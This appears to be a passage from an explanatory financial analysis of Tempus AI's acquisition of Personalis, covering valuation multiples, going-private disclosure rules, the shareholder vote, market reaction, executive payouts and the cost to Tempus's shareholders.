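But Exact was a much larger company with an established screening test, and buyers pay more for each dollar of revenue when they expect it to grow quickly. Personalis's managers expected revenue to rise by 59% in 2027. Natera's purchase of Foresight and Quest's purchase of Haystack would be closer matches, since both targets were small companies developing MRD tests. Morgan Stanley included these purchases in a list of 16 deals but didn't give their individual multiples. Tempus paid about 26 times Personalis's revenue from the previous year, compared with a median of 12 times and a range of 5.6 to 29.4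 times for the deals on the list.

The gap is smaller when the price is compared with forecast revenue for 2028. Tempus paid about 10 times the revenue it expected Personalis to have that year, close to the median of 9.4 for the listed companies in Morgan Stanley's comparison. If Personalis's own forecast is right, Tempus paid about six times 2028 revenue.

### Extra disclosure, but no separate vote

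A large shareholder that buys the rest of a company may know more about it than the other owners do, or have some influence over its board. US securities rules therefore require extra disclosure when an affiliate, a party that may share control of a company, takes it off the stock market in a "going private" transaction. The companies treated the merger as one of these transactions, presumably because Tempus had a 12% stake and helped sell the test.

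Under Rule 13e-3, Tempus and Lefkofsky had to explain why they wanted the merger and whether they thought it was fair to Personalis's unaffiliated shareholders, those who were neither insiders nor connected with Tempus. They said it was fair and adopted the reasons of Personalis's board, though they had not commissioned a valuation to test this. The companies also had to publish the presentations behind the fairness opinions, including 12 earlier sets of material that Centerview and TD Cowen had shown Personalis's board. Shareholders could therefore see that TD Cowen's valuation had fallen.

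The rule doesn't require a separate vote by the other shareholders, but in many deals with a large shareholder, the board asks for approval from a majority of them so that the buyer can't help outvote them. Personalis's board decided that it didn't need such a vote, or someone to negotiate only for the unaffiliated shareholders. It pointed out that all the directors who weren't employees had approved the deal, and that the board had met often, taken outside advice and compared competing proposals. None of these steps let the unaffiliated shareholders reject the deal, as a separate vote would have.

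### The vote on November 30

Personalis's shareholders approved the merger by 79,309,965 votes to 7,872,154, with 1,002,761 abstentions, according to secwatch.observer. The votes in favor were about 91% of those cast for or against and 73% of the 108,387,392 shares outstanding.

Those totals include the votes of Merck and Tempus, which had promised to vote yes. Tempus held about 13.0 million shares in August, and Merck held about 14.0 million if it had kept everything it bought in 2024. If both voted all their shares, subtracting those shares from the totals gives an estimate of how the other shareholders voted.

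| Shares, in millions | All shareholders | Merck and Tempus | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 79.3 | 27.1 | 52.2 |
| Against | 7.9 | 0 | 7.9 |
| Abstained | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Not voted | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| **Total** | **108.4** | **27.1** | **81.3** |

Among the other shareholders, about 87% of the votes cast for or against were in favor. Those votes represented 64% of all the shares they owned, so the merger would comfortably have passed a separate vote. The directors and executives owned about half a million shares, too few to change the result.

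However, the merger would have narrowly failed without Merck's and Tempus's votes. Delaware law normally requires more than half of all outstanding shares to be voted in favor of a merger, which here meant about 54.2 million. The other shareholders voted 52.2 million in favor.

The vote is also weaker evidence of fairness than it looks. Shareholders who dislike a merger often sell before the meeting, and many of the buyers are funds that hope to profit when the deal closes and nearly always vote yes. Tempus's shares had also recovered by November 30, so voting no meant giving up a nearly certain $16.25.

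### How the market reacted

Personalis's shares fell by about 5% before the market opened on July 20, and Tempus's fell by about 4%, according to InternetUA's *Американська Tempus AI купує виробника тестів для виявлення раку Personalis* (2026). The fall in Personalis's shares was unusual, because a company's shares usually jump when another company agrees to buy it. A buyer's shares commonly fall, because investors often fear that it has paid too much.

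The fall in Personalis's shares is more surprising. Some traders had probably hoped for a higher price, but the shares fell much further than that could explain. Over the first five business days after the announcement, they closed at an average of $12.38, 24% below the agreed price and even below the price on July 16.

The most likely cause was the payment in Tempus shares, which would be worth less than $16.25 if Tempus's average price fell below $48.42. For that risk alone to explain a price of $12.38, investors would have had to expect an average of about $37. They were probably allowing for a smaller fall and some chance that the merger would be delayed or abandoned.

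### Objections from Personalis's side

Critics could say that the directors exposed shareholders to that risk for little premium. In the directors' defense, Personalis could cancel if Tempus's shares fell too far, and Tempus's shares recovered in time. But the recovery owed more to luck than to the contract. Anyone who had to sell Personalis shares in late July received far less than the board had negotiated, and less than the shares had been worth before the announcement.

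Executives also had a personal interest in a sale. Christopher Hall, Personalis's chief executive, would receive about $12.7 million if he lost his job after the merger: $1.3 million in cash, about $57,000 in benefits, and the rest in stock awards he would otherwise have had to wait for. The equivalent figures were $5.4 million for Richard Chen, another executive, and $4.8 million for Aaron Tachibana. These estimates use the $12.38 share price, so the awards were worth more at $16.25. The officers were not expected to keep their jobs. The six outside directors each held shares and awards worth $2.8 million to $3.4 million, and any awards they hadn't yet earned became theirs when the deal closed.

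Such payments can make a sale more attractive to managers than staying independent. They don't explain why the board chose Tempus over Party A, the rival bidder, because a sale to any buyer should have triggered the same benefits. Hall also had a strong reason to seek a high price. He had an interest in about 2.5 million shares, counting options and stock awards, so each extra dollar per share was worth about $2.5 million to him. In a separate advisory vote, shareholders approved the executives' payments by 81,995,428 to 4,962,692, a wider margin than for the merger.

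Two law firms looked for shareholders who thought the price was too low. Kahn Swick & Foti's *Mergers & Acquisitions* describes an investigation into whether the price and the process that led to it were adequate. Bleichmar Fonti & Auld's *PSNL Shareholder Notice* (2026) announced a similar investigation on November 3. Law firms publish such notices after many mergers to find clients. Neither notice reported a lawsuit, and Personalis and Tempus knew of no legal proceedings over the merger as of the end of August.

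### The cost to Tempus's shareholders

Tempus's shareholders had more reason to complain, and they didn't get a vote. In July, investors valued Tempus at about 6.6 times its expected 2026 revenue. Tempus used its shares, along with cash, to buy Personalis at about 19 times revenue, nearly three times its own multiple.

Tempus forecasts that Personalis will use about $444 million of cash from 2027 through 2033 and won't generate any until 2034. On that forecast, Tempus would not recover this cash and the $1.5 billion purchase price until 2040, even without counting interest.

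Morgan Stanley valued a Personalis share at $17.00 or more even on that cautious forecast, which supports the price. But that value depends on the low discount rate and on what happens after 2040. In the simplified calculation at 12.8%, almost 90% of the value comes from the years after the forecast ends. If investors wanted a return of 15% or more from a business whose profits are so distant and uncertain, Tempus paid too much by its own estimates.
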